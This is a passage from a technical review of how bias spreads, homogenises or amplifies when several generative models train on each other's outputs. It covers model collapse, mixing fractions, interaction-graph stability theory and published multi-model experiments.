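# Coordinated evaluation of feedback loops among several generative models: measuring how bias spreads

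## Background: models trained on each other's outputs

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text, images or records and produces new examples of the same kind. Developers gather much of their training data from the web, which now holds a great deal of text and imagery made by generative models. When later models train on this material and add their own outputs to the web, they create a feedback loop. Researchers have mostly studied loops in which a single model learns from its own outputs. On the web, many models learn from each other's outputs, so a bias in one, such as a tendency to describe nurses as women, may spread to the others and eventually return to the first.

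### Three companies and their biographies

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each run a language model that writes short professional biographies. Customers post the results on staff pages, conference sites and networking profiles. Some months later, all three companies scrape those pages to train their next models. A's new model then learns from text written by all three old models, and probably nobody at A can tell where each text came from. If B's old model tended to leave out women's qualifications, A and C have now trained their new models on examples of that omission. B will collect the same omission, perhaps in a stronger form, when it next scrapes text from A's and C's models.

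Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) describe almost exactly this workflow, for any number of companies, in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*. In their version, each company holds some private human data and shares some public human data with the rest. The newest models together generate a public pool of synthetic text, every company draws on it, and the cycle repeats. The companies never exchange private data, but one company's private data can still influence the others' models through the synthetic text.

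A *generator* is a model whose outputs, called *synthetic data*, are used to train itself or other models. A *round* is one pass of the loop, in which the companies train, generate biographies, redistribute them and measure the results. An *ecosystem* is all the generators in one experiment and the data they exchange. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, draw an ecosystem as a network, with an arrow from each generator to every generator that trains on its output. Each arrow's weight is the share of the receiving generator's synthetic data that comes from that source, so the weights into each generator add up to 1. If A takes half of its synthetic biographies from its own model and a quarter from each rival, its weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This weighted network is called the *interaction graph*.

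The weights don't specify how much of A's training data is synthetic. That share, from 0 to 1, is the *mixing fraction*. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write it as λ, so human data makes up 1 − λ of the training mixture. Wei and colleagues use λ for the weight of synthetic data relative to human data, which can exceed 1. In their notation, λ = 1 means an even split (a mixing fraction of 0.5), but in Xie and Hu's it means no human data, so two laboratories that exchanged settings without noticing the difference would run different experiments. Dividing Wei and colleagues' λ by 1 + λ gives the mixing fraction.

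### What may change over the rounds

*Bias amplification* is growth over rounds in a measured disparity or skew, relative to a stated baseline. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,518 US political news articles, split evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote synthetic versions of the articles, which the team used to train the next version, and they repeated this for ten generations. A separate classifier judged the political leaning of each article. It labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before any fine-tuning, 53.7% after training on the human articles, and 67.6% by the sixth synthetic generation. The bias therefore grew by about 21 percentage points relative to the original GPT-2, or about 14 relative to the model trained on human articles.

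Feedback loops do not always amplify traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism in language models, then trained each generation on its predecessor's output. They counted a run as amplification only if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first model with the planted trait. When the models trained on free-form documents, 12 of 270 runs met that threshold. Amplification was reliable only when each model continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to those of the original model. When they restarted every cycle from the original model, the effect mostly vanished. The study tested planted personas and beliefs, not disparities between groups of people, but its results are a good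 reason to test for amplification rather than assume it.

*Homogenisation* is a different outcome, in which the outputs of different generators become more alike. Suppose A, B and C describe 60%, 75% and 90% of nurses as women, and after some rounds all three settle at 75%. The generators have homogenised with no change in their average, although the skew has grown in A and shrunk in C. In experiments with language models, Vu and colleagues found that training on other models' text could expose a model to concepts missing from its original data and make the models perform more alike on shared tasks.

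### Model collapse and the first call for coordination

The best-known hazard of these loops is *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) defines it as "a degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models", in which the data generated by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

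"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" traces model collapse to three kinds of error that compound over generations. A model may be unable to represent the true pattern, or the training procedure may fail to find it, but the main source of error is that every training sample is finite. Suppose one human biography in 40,000 describes a male midwife. A sample of 30,000 biographies will contain 0.75 of these on average, and a little under half the time it will contain none. A generator trained on a sample with none has no example to learn from, and successors trained only on its output are unlikely to recover the case.

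In their language model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then trained each generation on the output of the one before, without using any other developer's model. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 20 to 28 on the original task when they kept no human data, and rose only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it.

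The paper's closing discussion considers provenance, meaning which text on the web came from a model. It suggests "community-wide coordination" as one option, so that those who build and deploy language models "share the information needed to resolve questions of provenance". This is an appeal for records about data, and citing it as a call for joint experiments would overstate it. Such records still matter for those experiments, because without them nobody can draw the interaction graph of the real web, and experimenters have to assume one.

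### Statistical error and social bias

The same discussion links collapse to fairness on the grounds that rare events are often the ones that matter to marginalised groups. Collapse and bias are nevertheless different problems. The word "bias" makes them easier to confuse, since statisticians also use it for a systematic error in an estimate.

A generator's statistical error is the distance between its output and the data it should have learned to imitate. A social bias is a disparity in how it treats or portrays groups of people, measured against a norm of fair treatment rather than the training data. If 85% of the nurses in the human biographies are women and the generator reproduces exactly 85%, it has no statistical error on that point but has inherited the whole skew. A generator that garbles dates and employers equally for men and women has a large error but adds no disparity. *Data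 Feedback Loops* (2022), an early study of these loops, ties stability to training procedures that yield a model about as biased as its training data, so a loop that is stable in this sense preserves the existing bias.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured both bias and general ability. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human biographies from 28 professions and then, in repeated rounds, on biographies the model had generated. The model continued the opening words of a human biography in "seeded" runs and wrote a new biography after seeing three human examples in "few-shot" runs. To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician, and calculated a gap score from the difference in its success between men's and women's biographies. They measured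 general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Stage | Gender gap score | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After training on human biographies | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| Seeded, round 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 |
| Seeded, round 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 |
| Few-shot, round 2 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| Few-shot, round 5 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

In the first seeded round, the gap widened while general ability barely changed. By the fifth few-shot round, the model's MMLU score was at about chance, yet the gap had fallen almost to its starting point. This may be partly because the model had become worse at recognising professions, with accuracy on that task dropping from 80% to 72%. Two other measures of gender bias rose over the same run, so the finding that the model collapsed without an increase in bias applies only to this gap.

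In the political experiment by Wang and colleagues, one countermeasure limited both collapse and the rightward drift when GPT-2 started from balanced articles, but it failed to stop the bias from growing when GPT-2 started from centrist articles only. This is further evidence that an experiment on bias needs to measure bias directly rather than infer it from a quality score.

### Replace, accumulate, subsample

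Developers also choose what to do with old data when new data arrives, and researchers distinguish three regimes. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) contrasted the first two in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Under *replace*, each round's training set consists only of new synthetic data. Under *accumulate*, the developer adds the new synthetic data to all earlier data, including the original human data. Vu and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Kazdan and colleagues, describe a third regime, *accumulate and subsample*, in which the developer keeps everything but trains on a sample of fixed size.

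Say that each company begins with 30,000 human biographies and collects 30,000 new synthetic ones before every later round. Counting the first, all-human training as round 0, the training sets in round 4 look like this:

| Regime | Size of training set | Human biographies in it | Mixing fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 30,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Accumulate | 150,000 | 30,000 | 0.8 |
| Accumulate and subsample | 30,000, drawn at random from 150,000 | about 6,000 | about 0.8 |

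The last two rows have the same mixing fraction but differ fivefold in the amount of human text, so the fraction alone does not describe an experiment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the choice of regime can determine whether error keeps growing. Vu and colleagues consider the third regime the most realistic, because developers reuse old data and add newly scraped pages but have limited computing power.

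### How likely is cross-training?

Language models share training sources. Vu and colleagues found from published model descriptions that the GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi families all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM all used Wikipedia and collections of books. Developers largely stopped publishing such details after 2023, so overlap among current models is inferred from earlier practice. The overlap matters because companies that scrape the same sites will pick up the same synthetic text there, although sharing human-written text does not by itself mean that models are training on each other's outputs.

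Other models learned directly from model outputs, and Wei and colleagues list several. The language model Orca learned from answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4, Phi-3 relied heavily on text from larger models, and the image generators DALL·E 3 and PixArt-α trained on captions that other models had written or refined. Even in research on model collapse, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained their first language models on "real" stories that came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

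Developers call it distillation when they deliberately train one model, usually a weaker one, on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, but accuses three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September 2026. Both allegations come from companies that compete with the accused and have an interest in the matter.

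Most of these examples run in one direction. Orca was trained on GPT-4's answers, but no available evidence shows that a later GPT was trained on Orca's text. A loop requires later versions of the first model to train on the second model's output. The most likely route is the open web, where any developer's next scrape can collect any model's published output.

### What a coordinated evaluation is

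In a coordinated evaluation, several research groups agree on a set of experiments and run them so that they can pool the results. In the biography example, one group might build the three-company ecosystem from small language models, a second might repeat it with different generators but the same interaction graph, and a third might change only the mixing fraction. All three would measure the same gap, from the same baseline, on the same held-out human data, which consists of human-written biographies that no generator trains on.

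Participants in a coordinated evaluation have to agree on terms early. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and described two teams that drew opposite conclusions from the same figure because they defined the term differently. A shared plan would also combine two kinds of work that have so far been separate. Wang and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues tracked a social bias through successive versions of one model. Vu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues let several generators interact, but studied performance, stability and diversity rather than social bias.

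## Why several generators are harder to study than one

An experimenter who trains one generator on its own output has to decide how much human data to keep and what to do with old synthetic data. With several generators, the experimenter must also decide which of them learn from which, and in what proportions. Any of these choices can change the outcome for every generator, even those it does not directly involve. Wei and colleagues built a mathematical model that covers any number of generators, and its smallest cases can be worked through by hand.

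### The retraining rule

At the start, each generator in the model has learned only from its own human data, which may differ from the others' data. In every later round, it takes on the parameters that maximise this sum:

*fit to its own human data + λ × weighted average of its fit to each source's latest output*

"Fit" means the average log-probability that the generator gives to the examples, a standard training objective for generative models. The weights come from the interaction graph, written as a table, W, with one row per receiving generator and one column per source. Each row sums to 1. A generator that trains on its own output has a positive weight on the diagonal.

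Each generator has its own λ, and a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of its training mixture is synthetic. For example, if λ is 3, three-quarters of the mixture is synthetic.

Under this rule, each generator keeps its human data throughout but swaps its old synthetic data for new in every round, so its mixing fraction never changes. This differs from the "replace", "accumulate", and "accumulate and subsample" rules.

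### Two generators that train on each other

An ecosystem is at equilibrium when another round of retraining would leave every generator unchanged. In this theory, a lone generator that fits its human data as well as it can is already at equilibrium, because training on its own output does not move it away from that fit. This is generally not true of generators that learn from each other. Even if each fits its own human data as well as it can, training on the others' output changes it. Wei and colleagues prove that these separate best fits still form a joint equilibrium if all the generators have the same human data and have learned to produce the same distribution of outputs. Competing companies are unlikely to meet either condition exactly.

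Suppose companies A and B measure bias as the share of men's biographies that mention qualifications minus the share of women's that do. This gap is 0 in A's human data and 0.6 in B's, and every dataset covers equal numbers of men and women. If each company trains only on its own human data and its own model's output, and the models make no errors, the gap stays at 0 for A and 0.6 for B, whatever their λ.

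Now let each company take all its synthetic data from the other. At equilibrium, the two biases must satisfy

*A's bias = (0 + λ_A × B's bias) / (1 + λ_A)*

*B's bias = (0.6 + λ_B × A's bias) / (1 + λ_B)*

With λ = 1 for both, A's bias is half of B's, and B's is 0.3 plus half of A's, which gives 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. If A's λ rises to 3 while B's stays at 1, A's bias settles at 0.36 and B's at 0.48.

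The general formula solves these equations for any number of generators:

*F = (I + ΛL)⁻¹ [F_data + (I + Λ)R]*

F lists the biases at equilibrium, and F_data lists the biases in the human data. Λ is the diagonal matrix of the generators' λs, I is the identity matrix, and L is I − W. R lists each generator's error, the difference between the bias in its output and the bias in the mixture it trained on. The formula works for any bias that is an average of a fixed score over a generator's outputs, which excludes a ratio between two groups. The qualifications gap is such an average only because every dataset covers men and women equally.

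| Arrangement | Error | A | B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone, any λ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Linked, λ = 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Linked, λ = 3 and 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Each alone, λ = 1 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Linked, λ = 1 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Each alone, λ = 3 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Linked, λ = 3 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

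In the second row, the mean is unchanged, as in the earlier example of the nurses, but A's customers now get biographies with a gap of 20 percentage points where there used to be none. Without errors, the mean never changes if all generators have the same λ and each one's output carries the same total weight across the ecosystem. Symmetrical experiments are therefore the most likely to hide a transfer of bias behind an unchanged mean.

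The mean rises in the third row because A now relies on B more than B relies on A. The formula also gives the weight of each company's human data in the final biases. With λ = 3 and 1, B's human data has a weight of 60% in A's final bias, although A never trains on that data. Without errors, every final bias is a weighted average of the biases in the human data, so exchange can spread bias but can't make any generator more biased than the most biased human data, which here is B's.

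Errors remove that ceiling. In the lower rows, each generator's output is assumed to have a gap 0.05 wider than the mixture it trained on. With λ = 1 for both, the error adds 0.10 to each company's bias and raises the mean to 0.40, whether or not the companies exchange data. Without isolated controls, researchers might attribute this rise to the exchange, although the models would have produced it alone. With λ = 3 and 1, the linked mean rises from 0.30 to 0.55. Transfer accounts for 0.12 of the increase and error for 0.13, and an experiment has to separate such contributions to assign bias to a source.

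The generators' gaps can also swing above and below their equilibrium values before settling. With λ = 1 and no error, if both companies retrain at the same time, both have a gap of 0.30 after one round. Researchers who stopped the experiment there would report complete homogenisation. After the second round, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.45, and after the third they are 0.225 and 0.375. The swings halve every round as the gaps settle at 0.20 and 0.40. If B instead waits each time for A's new model, the pair reaches the same equilibrium without the swings.

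### How exchange changes diversity

Wei and colleagues convert the generators' outputs to numerical features and measure diversity as the variance between the generators' averages. If the weights are symmetric, all generators have the same λ and none makes errors, diversity at equilibrium is at most 1/(1 + λμ)² of the diversity in the human data. Here μ measures how well connected the graph is. It is close to 0 if two groups of generators barely exchange data, and it is 2 for a pair that train only on each other. With λ = 1, the limit for A and B is one-ninth. In the example, the difference between them shrinks to a third, from 0.6 to 0.2, so the variance falls to exactly one-ninth.

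Their bound for other graphs is much weaker. It is never lower than twice the diversity in the human data, so it can't show that diversity falls. Lopsided exchange can raise diversity. Suppose that four generators have human data with biases of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and that only the third learns from another generator, taking its synthetic data from the fourth with λ = 3. The third settles at 0.75, much closer to the fourth, but the variance across all four rises slightly, from 0.188 to 0.199.

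### Whether the generators reach equilibrium

An equilibrium is useful for prediction only if the generators move towards it. Suppose that an unlucky sample in one round makes B's output slightly more biased than usual. The disturbance enters A's training data, A's retraining shrinks or enlarges it, and it returns to B in the next round. The theory limits the effect of each retraining with a *local amplification factor*:

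*β = λM / (α + λ(α − Lε))*

In this formula, α is the sharpness of the peak in the generator's fit to its human data. A sharper peak makes the generator change less, so a larger α makes β smaller. M is the largest effect that a change in any of the generator's sources can have on its training. ε is the largest distance between its human data and the output of any source, and L (here a number, not the matrix above) limits how much such a distance can alter the peak. β increases with λ.

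Multiplying each row of W by the receiving generator's β gives the matrix diag(β)W. Each entry is an upper limit on how much of a small disturbance passes from one source to one receiver in one round. The *spectral radius* of a matrix, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether a disturbance grows or fades when repeatedly multiplied by the matrix. If the spectral radius of diag(β)W is below 1, small disturbances die out and the equilibrium is stable.

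Suppose A has a β of 1.5, B has a β of 0.5, and they train only on each other. A disturbance that passes through both shrinks to at most 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its size. That takes two rounds, so the factor per round is the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87. This is the *cycle gain*, the geometric mean of the factors around a closed path in the graph. The pair is stable even though A can enlarge a disturbance. If A trained on its own output with the same β, its cycle gain would be 1.5 and stability would no longer be guaranteed.

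The spectral radius is at least as large as the largest cycle gain, so one strong cycle voids the guarantee for the whole ecosystem. The guarantee can also fail when every cycle is weak, because a disturbance can travel along many cycles at once. In a densely connected four-node example, Wei and colleagues calculated a spectral radius of 0.9, although the largest cycle gain was only 0.225.

Because the rows of W add up to 1, the spectral radius of diag(β)W doesn't depend on the graph when all generators have the same β; it equals that β. Within this theory, the graph therefore affects the stability guarantee only when the generators have different βs or when changing the graph changes their βs. An experiment with near-identical generators could compare many graphs and find little difference in stability.

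Changing the graph usually changes the βs, because M and ε depend on a generator's sources. This is one reason why single-generator results don't apply to several generators. For one generator training on its own output, the condition reduces to λ < α/(2Lε), a threshold known from single-model research. In this case, ε is the distance between the generator's output and its own human data. If the generator imitates its data almost perfectly, ε is close to 0, and the condition allows a very large share of its own output in training. In an ecosystem, ε also includes the distance to other generators' output, which better training cannot remove if the companies hold different human data.

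For this guarantee, Wei and colleagues assume that an equilibrium exists, since proving this for ecosystems in general is much harder. They also assume that each generator's fit to its human data has a single smooth peak near that equilibrium, that α is greater than Lε for every generator, and that the generators train perfectly on unlimited samples. Even then, stability is *local*. Generators that start close enough to the equilibrium will approach it, but the theorem gives no minimum size for this region and doesn't cover generators that start outside it. Companies with very different human data may well fall outside the guarantee, even though bias has the furthest to spread between them.

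Failing the condition also does not prove that an ecosystem is unstable. For the dense four-node example, the condition guarantees stability up to a mixing fraction of 0.556, but the exact limit is 0.833.

### Isolated runs cannot be added up

Studying each generator alone and combining the results can make a set of generators look much less stable than it is, as the same four-node calculation shows. Three of the nodes, simple equations that stand in for generators, had a sensitivity of 1, and the fourth had a sensitivity of 1.8. When each node learned only from itself, the fourth became unstable above a mixing fraction of 0.556, which made the set unstable. When the nodes exchanged data, this limit rose to between 0.825 and 0.860, depending on the graph.

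Studying a generator in isolation can make an ecosystem look safer than it is. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, divide a generator's error by the error it would have had after training on the same amount of human data. They say the generator has collapsed if this ratio grows without limit. In one of their examples, three generators train only on each other and eventually collapse. A fourth trains on human data and on the output of one of the three, and it collapses too, even if 90% of its training data is human. An isolated run with 90% human data would not have revealed this risk.

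Adding a single arrow can make every generator in a network collapse. In another example, one generator trains once on human data and never again. Four others learn from it, directly or through each other, and one of the four also receives fresh human data. None of the five collapses. Wu and colleagues then add an arrow so that the first generator retrains on the output of one of the others. Those two now form a closed loop with no outside input, and all five generators collapse, including the one that still receives human data. In simulations with three simple statistical models and 1,000 independent trials, the error ratios stayed below 5 on the original graph, but with the extra arrow the largest passed 80 after 50 rounds. Image generators trained on the same two graphs behaved similarly.

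The theory by Wu and colleagues focuses on sampling error but assumes that all generators are trained to match the same distribution. The theory by Wei and colleagues allows each generator its own human data but leaves out sampling error. Companies train on different data and finite samples, so an experiment on bias would need to allow for both.

Sampling error in Wu and colleagues' linear regression case averages to zero, unlike the steady error of 0.05 in the earlier example, so a collapsing model does not drift in a consistent direction. If a measure of bias drifted in the same way, it might rise in one run and fall in the next, and the average over many runs could stay flat even though the measure drifted in every run.

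### One change reaches every generator's data

In an experiment with one generator, a laboratory can change one part of the training data and keep the rest fixed. When several generators train on each other's output, changing one generator's data also changes what the others train on. Their altered output then enters the first generator's training data in later rounds.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two generators whose users select their preferred outputs for later training. Earlier theoretical work found that such curation gradually moves a single generator towards its users' preferences. With two generators, more curation can move a generator away from those preferences.

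Zhang and colleagues ran their image experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One image generator's users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. At first, half of each generator's training data was real and half was curated synthetic data. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm generator's 8,000 training images per round, which raised its curated share from 50% to 60%. When at most 30% of the warm generator's synthetic data came from the cool generator, the extra curation made its output warmer, as intended. In a setting where that share was larger, many of the added images came from the cool generator, and the same addition made the warm generator's output less warm.

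They also give a worked example, with a text model and an image model, in which curation backfires at equilibrium. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because, under their retraining rule, a small disturbance can grow about 1.6-fold each time it passes through both models, so repeated training would move the models away from that equilibrium.

An attempt to reduce bias could have the same problem as this attempt to make images warmer. If A removes biased biographies from its training data, the effect on A's next model depends partly on what B does with A's output. A laboratory that tested the filter on A alone would miss B's influence.

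### The number of possible graphs

If the graph matters this much, it would be safest to test every possible graph, but their number grows too quickly with the number of generators. Even if we ignore the weights and treat each arrow as either present or absent, K generators have K² possible arrows, counting the arrow from each generator to itself, and therefore 2 to the power K² possible graphs.

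| Generators | Possible arrows | On-off graphs | If the generators are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 3,044 |

In the last column, two graphs count as the same if swapping the generators' names turns one into the other. This saves a lot of work, but it is valid only if the generators are alike, and an experiment with such generators would be poor at detecting how the graph affects stability.

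Testing all 512 graphs for three generators, at four mixing fractions and with three replicates each, would take 6,144 runs. With ten rounds per run and all three generators trained each round, that comes to 184,320 trainings. Even this would leave out variation in the weights. In the earlier example, changing only A's λ raised A's bias from 0.20 to 0.36 on the same graph. Researchers will have to pick a handful of graphs and justify the choice.

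### The test with four image generators

Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to test their theory on four graphs. They used two diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, and two flow-matching models, which learn a continuous path from noise to an image. All four models started from publicly released versions. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then trained on 10,000 real and synthetic images, mixed according to the graph and the mixing fraction. In the first graph, the models were isolated. The second and third had the same arrows but different weights, and the fourth had shorter cycles.

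To test quality, the team gave all four models the full set of real images and measured the result with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the features of generated and real images are more alike. FID worsened on every graph as the mixing fraction rose. It changed differently on the second and third graphs, so the weights seem to matter as well as the arrows. The fourth graph appeared to limit the damage when real images remained in the mixture, but in related tests on artificial two-dimensional data, short cycles sometimes made things worse. The team concludes that the length of a cycle matters less than which models are in it.

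In the tests on artificial data, one of the four models was a generative adversarial network, which trains against a second network. It was less stable than the other three. When it was directly in the strongest cycles, errors rose in all four models. The effect was weaker in a similar graph that involved it less directly. One poor generator can evidently worsen its neighbours' results, and how much depends on its position in the graph.

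For the diversity test, the models received different real images. One had all ten classes, while the others had two or three each, such as cats and deer or dogs and frogs. Diversity generally fell as the mixing fraction rose, and it fell faster with the third graph's weights than with the second's, but it did not fall in the isolated models. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the models deteriorating in different ways, so a high diversity score can be a sign of failure. An experiment on homogenisation would also need to measure quality to distinguish this deterioration from real diversity.

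The results for the fourth graph are hard to interpret because the paper's descriptions of it conflict. Diversity fell more slowly on this graph than on the second and third at most mixing fractions. In the main text, the team attributes this to the fourth graph having fewer connections, but in the appendix they describe it as fully connected and say that the main experiments used the same graph. Until this is resolved, perhaps from the team's public code, the comparison is poor evidence that denser graphs homogenise models faster.

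A bigger weakness is that the CIFAR-10 tests report no repeat runs, whereas the tests on artificial data report averages over three independent runs. Wei and colleagues cite the resources each run requires and say that they varied the random seed from round to round instead. But those rounds all belong to the same run, and each builds on the one before, so they can't show how much a second run would have differed. Some of the differences between graphs may therefore be due to chance. The loss of quality at higher mixing fractions is more dependable because it appeared on all four graphs.

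## What existing multi-model experiments varied and found

The CIFAR-10 test by Wei and colleagues is one of a few studies in which several models learn from each other's output. Four more used language models, and another analyzed mathematically what happens when a text model and an image model train each other. Their conclusions don't obviously agree. Depending on the paper, learning from each other's output improves the models, makes them alike, or has almost no effect.

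### Learning a subject from another model

Vu and colleagues gave three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta, a different private dataset each: SciQ (physics, chemistry and biology questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ARC (school science questions). BookCorpus, a collection of books, served as the public human data. In each of 15 rounds, every model completed prompts from its own private set, and the team pooled the completions. Each model then trained on 12,500 examples drawn from its private data, the public data and the pool. The interaction graph was simple, with every model taking a third of its synthetic data from itself and a third from each of the others.

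The team varied the mixing fraction, which they call α, and the private share of the human data, β. Each took the values 0, 0.5 and 1. With both at 0.5, half of a model's training data was synthetic, a quarter private and a quarter public. (In words, the paper defines β as the size of the public data relative to the private data, which is the reverse of its formulas. Anyone repeating the experiment should follow the formulas.)

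Without synthetic data, the models did badly on each other's subjects. The SciQ model's loss on the mathematics problems was about 3 (a perplexity of roughly 20), compared with about 2 (roughly 7) for the mathematics model. At a mixing fraction of 0.5, the SciQ model's loss on mathematics fell to about 2, whatever the value of β. The two science models also helped each other, probably because their subjects overlap.

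Vu and colleagues call these similar scores homogenisation, but the scores are weak evidence of similar outputs. Two models can have the same loss on a set of problems and still give different answers to most of them.

The design also leaves the cause of the gain unclear. Raising the mixing fraction above 0 gave the SciQ model both text by other models and text about mathematics. A control in which the SciQ model answered the mathematics prompts itself would have separated these two effects. If the synthetic examples included their prompts, each model also received human-written questions from the others' private sets, which may explain some of the improvement. The team reports no repeat runs.

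### The linear theory behind the gains

To explain the pattern, Vu and colleagues replaced the language models with linear regressions. Each regression predicts a number from a list of features, and training consists of estimating one coefficient per feature. If a feature never occurs in a dataset, the data contain no evidence about its coefficient, and the estimate starts at 0. The estimates of all the models together follow one rule:

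*new estimates = P × (estimates from each human dataset alone) + Q × (last round's estimates) + noise*

The matrices P and Q depend on α, β and the features that each dataset covers. P determines how much the human data contribute, and Q determines how much the previous generation of models contributes. If the spectral radius of Q is below 1, the models' starting points gradually stop mattering.

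Suppose A's human data cover only one feature, B's cover only a second, and neither company has any public data. A's coefficient for the second feature starts at 0. In the next round, A's only examples of that feature come from B, so A adopts B's coefficient in full, apart from noise, at any mixing fraction above 0. This fits the experiment, in which the SciQ model caught up on mathematics at every value of β.

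Vu and colleagues prove that every model's average estimate approaches the truth if all the human data follow the same true coefficients, each model's training mixture covers every feature, and the spectral radius of Q is below 1. The variance of the estimates then levels off, but at a mixing fraction of 1 it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a calculation with four models and 15 features, all four models could be more accurate with small to moderate mixing fractions than with no exchange, and the improvement was greater when more of the human data were private.

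The assumption of a shared truth is the weak point for bias, because a model can learn a wrong coefficient from another model as easily as a correct one. If A had no human biographies of midwives, it would adopt B's entire picture of midwives in a single round. Nothing would then pull A's bias back towards 0, as its own human data did in the earlier example of the qualifications gap.

### Splitting one dataset among more models

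Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied models that could learn much less from each other than those in Vu and colleagues' experiment. They cut 0.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, into 7,500 blocks and divided the blocks at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same small model. In every round, each model wrote a continuation for each of its blocks. The researchers then shuffled all the continuations together and divided them equally among the models as the next round's training data. After the initial training on human text, the mixing fraction was therefore 1, and every model learned from all the others in about equal proportions.

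Hodel and West varied the number of models, running ten rounds with OPT-125m and ten with GPT-2, and measured the models' average perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text. Averaged over up to three rounds, a single OPT-125m had the lowest perplexity, but it then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started poorly and improved. Over the full ten rounds, four models had the lowest average for both OPT-125m and GPT-2. When the OPT-125m runs were extended to 20 rounds, the number of models with the lowest average perplexity kept rising.

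With larger versions of the two models (about 350 million parameters each), the best number of models over ten rounds was 16, the largest number tested. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with human text lowered perplexity, mainly for the single model, but barely changed the best number of models.

Each model's share of the data shrinks as models are added, which makes the results harder to interpret. A single model trains on 7,500 blocks per round, while each of sixteen trains on about 469. If training on degraded text does harm, a model that does a sixteenth as much of it may degrade less. Hodel and West accept this as part of the explanation. They attribute the rest to differences in content, arguing that a model's own output contains little it has not already learned, while another model's output may contain a good deal. They ran several checks to see whether simpler causes could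 explain the results.

| Check | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One OPT-125m trained on its own output, with different amounts of data | Similar perplexity at every size | Covers only a lone model |
| One model against two near-identical ones, each with the full dataset | The second copy did not prevent collapse | Stops at two models |
| Two models with different segments of text against two with the same segment | Different segments gave lower perplexity | The first pair had twice as much distinct human text |
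| OPT-125m paired with GPT-2 against two copies of either | The mixed pair did better | GPT-2 and OPT also differ in their original training data |
| A fresh OPT-125m trained on the output of 1 model or of 16 | Similar perplexity | The output of 16 models was no better for a newcomer |
| A model retrained repeatedly on the same human text | OPT-125m declined about as much as in self-training, and GPT-2 declined less | Overfitting may cause much of the decline in OPT-125m |

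The mixed pair is the best evidence that differences between models help, because both arrangements had two models and the same training text. But the main result is for 4 and 16 models, and none of these checks holds each model's data constant at those numbers. It's reasonable to conclude that splitting a fixed dataset among several models slowed their decline in this setting, but not that variety among the models was the main reason.

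Hodel and West's result has two further limitations. They measure an ecosystem's diversity with an index from ecology that ignores how much the models' outputs differ. For equally weighted models, the index is just the number of models. They also repeated only the single-model condition, four times, reasoning that larger ecosystems already average over several models. But models that train on each other's text pick up each other's chance variations, so sixteen models in one ecosystem are still only one replicate.

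### Holding each model's data constant

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Xiangyu Wang, 2026) is mainly about a mathematical analogy with epidemics, but it includes an experiment that varied the number of models without shrinking the data each one trained on. In each round, one, three or five copies of GPT-2 wrote a shared pool of 2,000 texts, and every copy then trained on the whole pool. Training started again from the original GPT-2 each round, and the loop ran for seven rounds after an initial round of training on human text.

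| Mixing fraction | Models | Rise in perplexity over the all-human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 85.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 85.6 |
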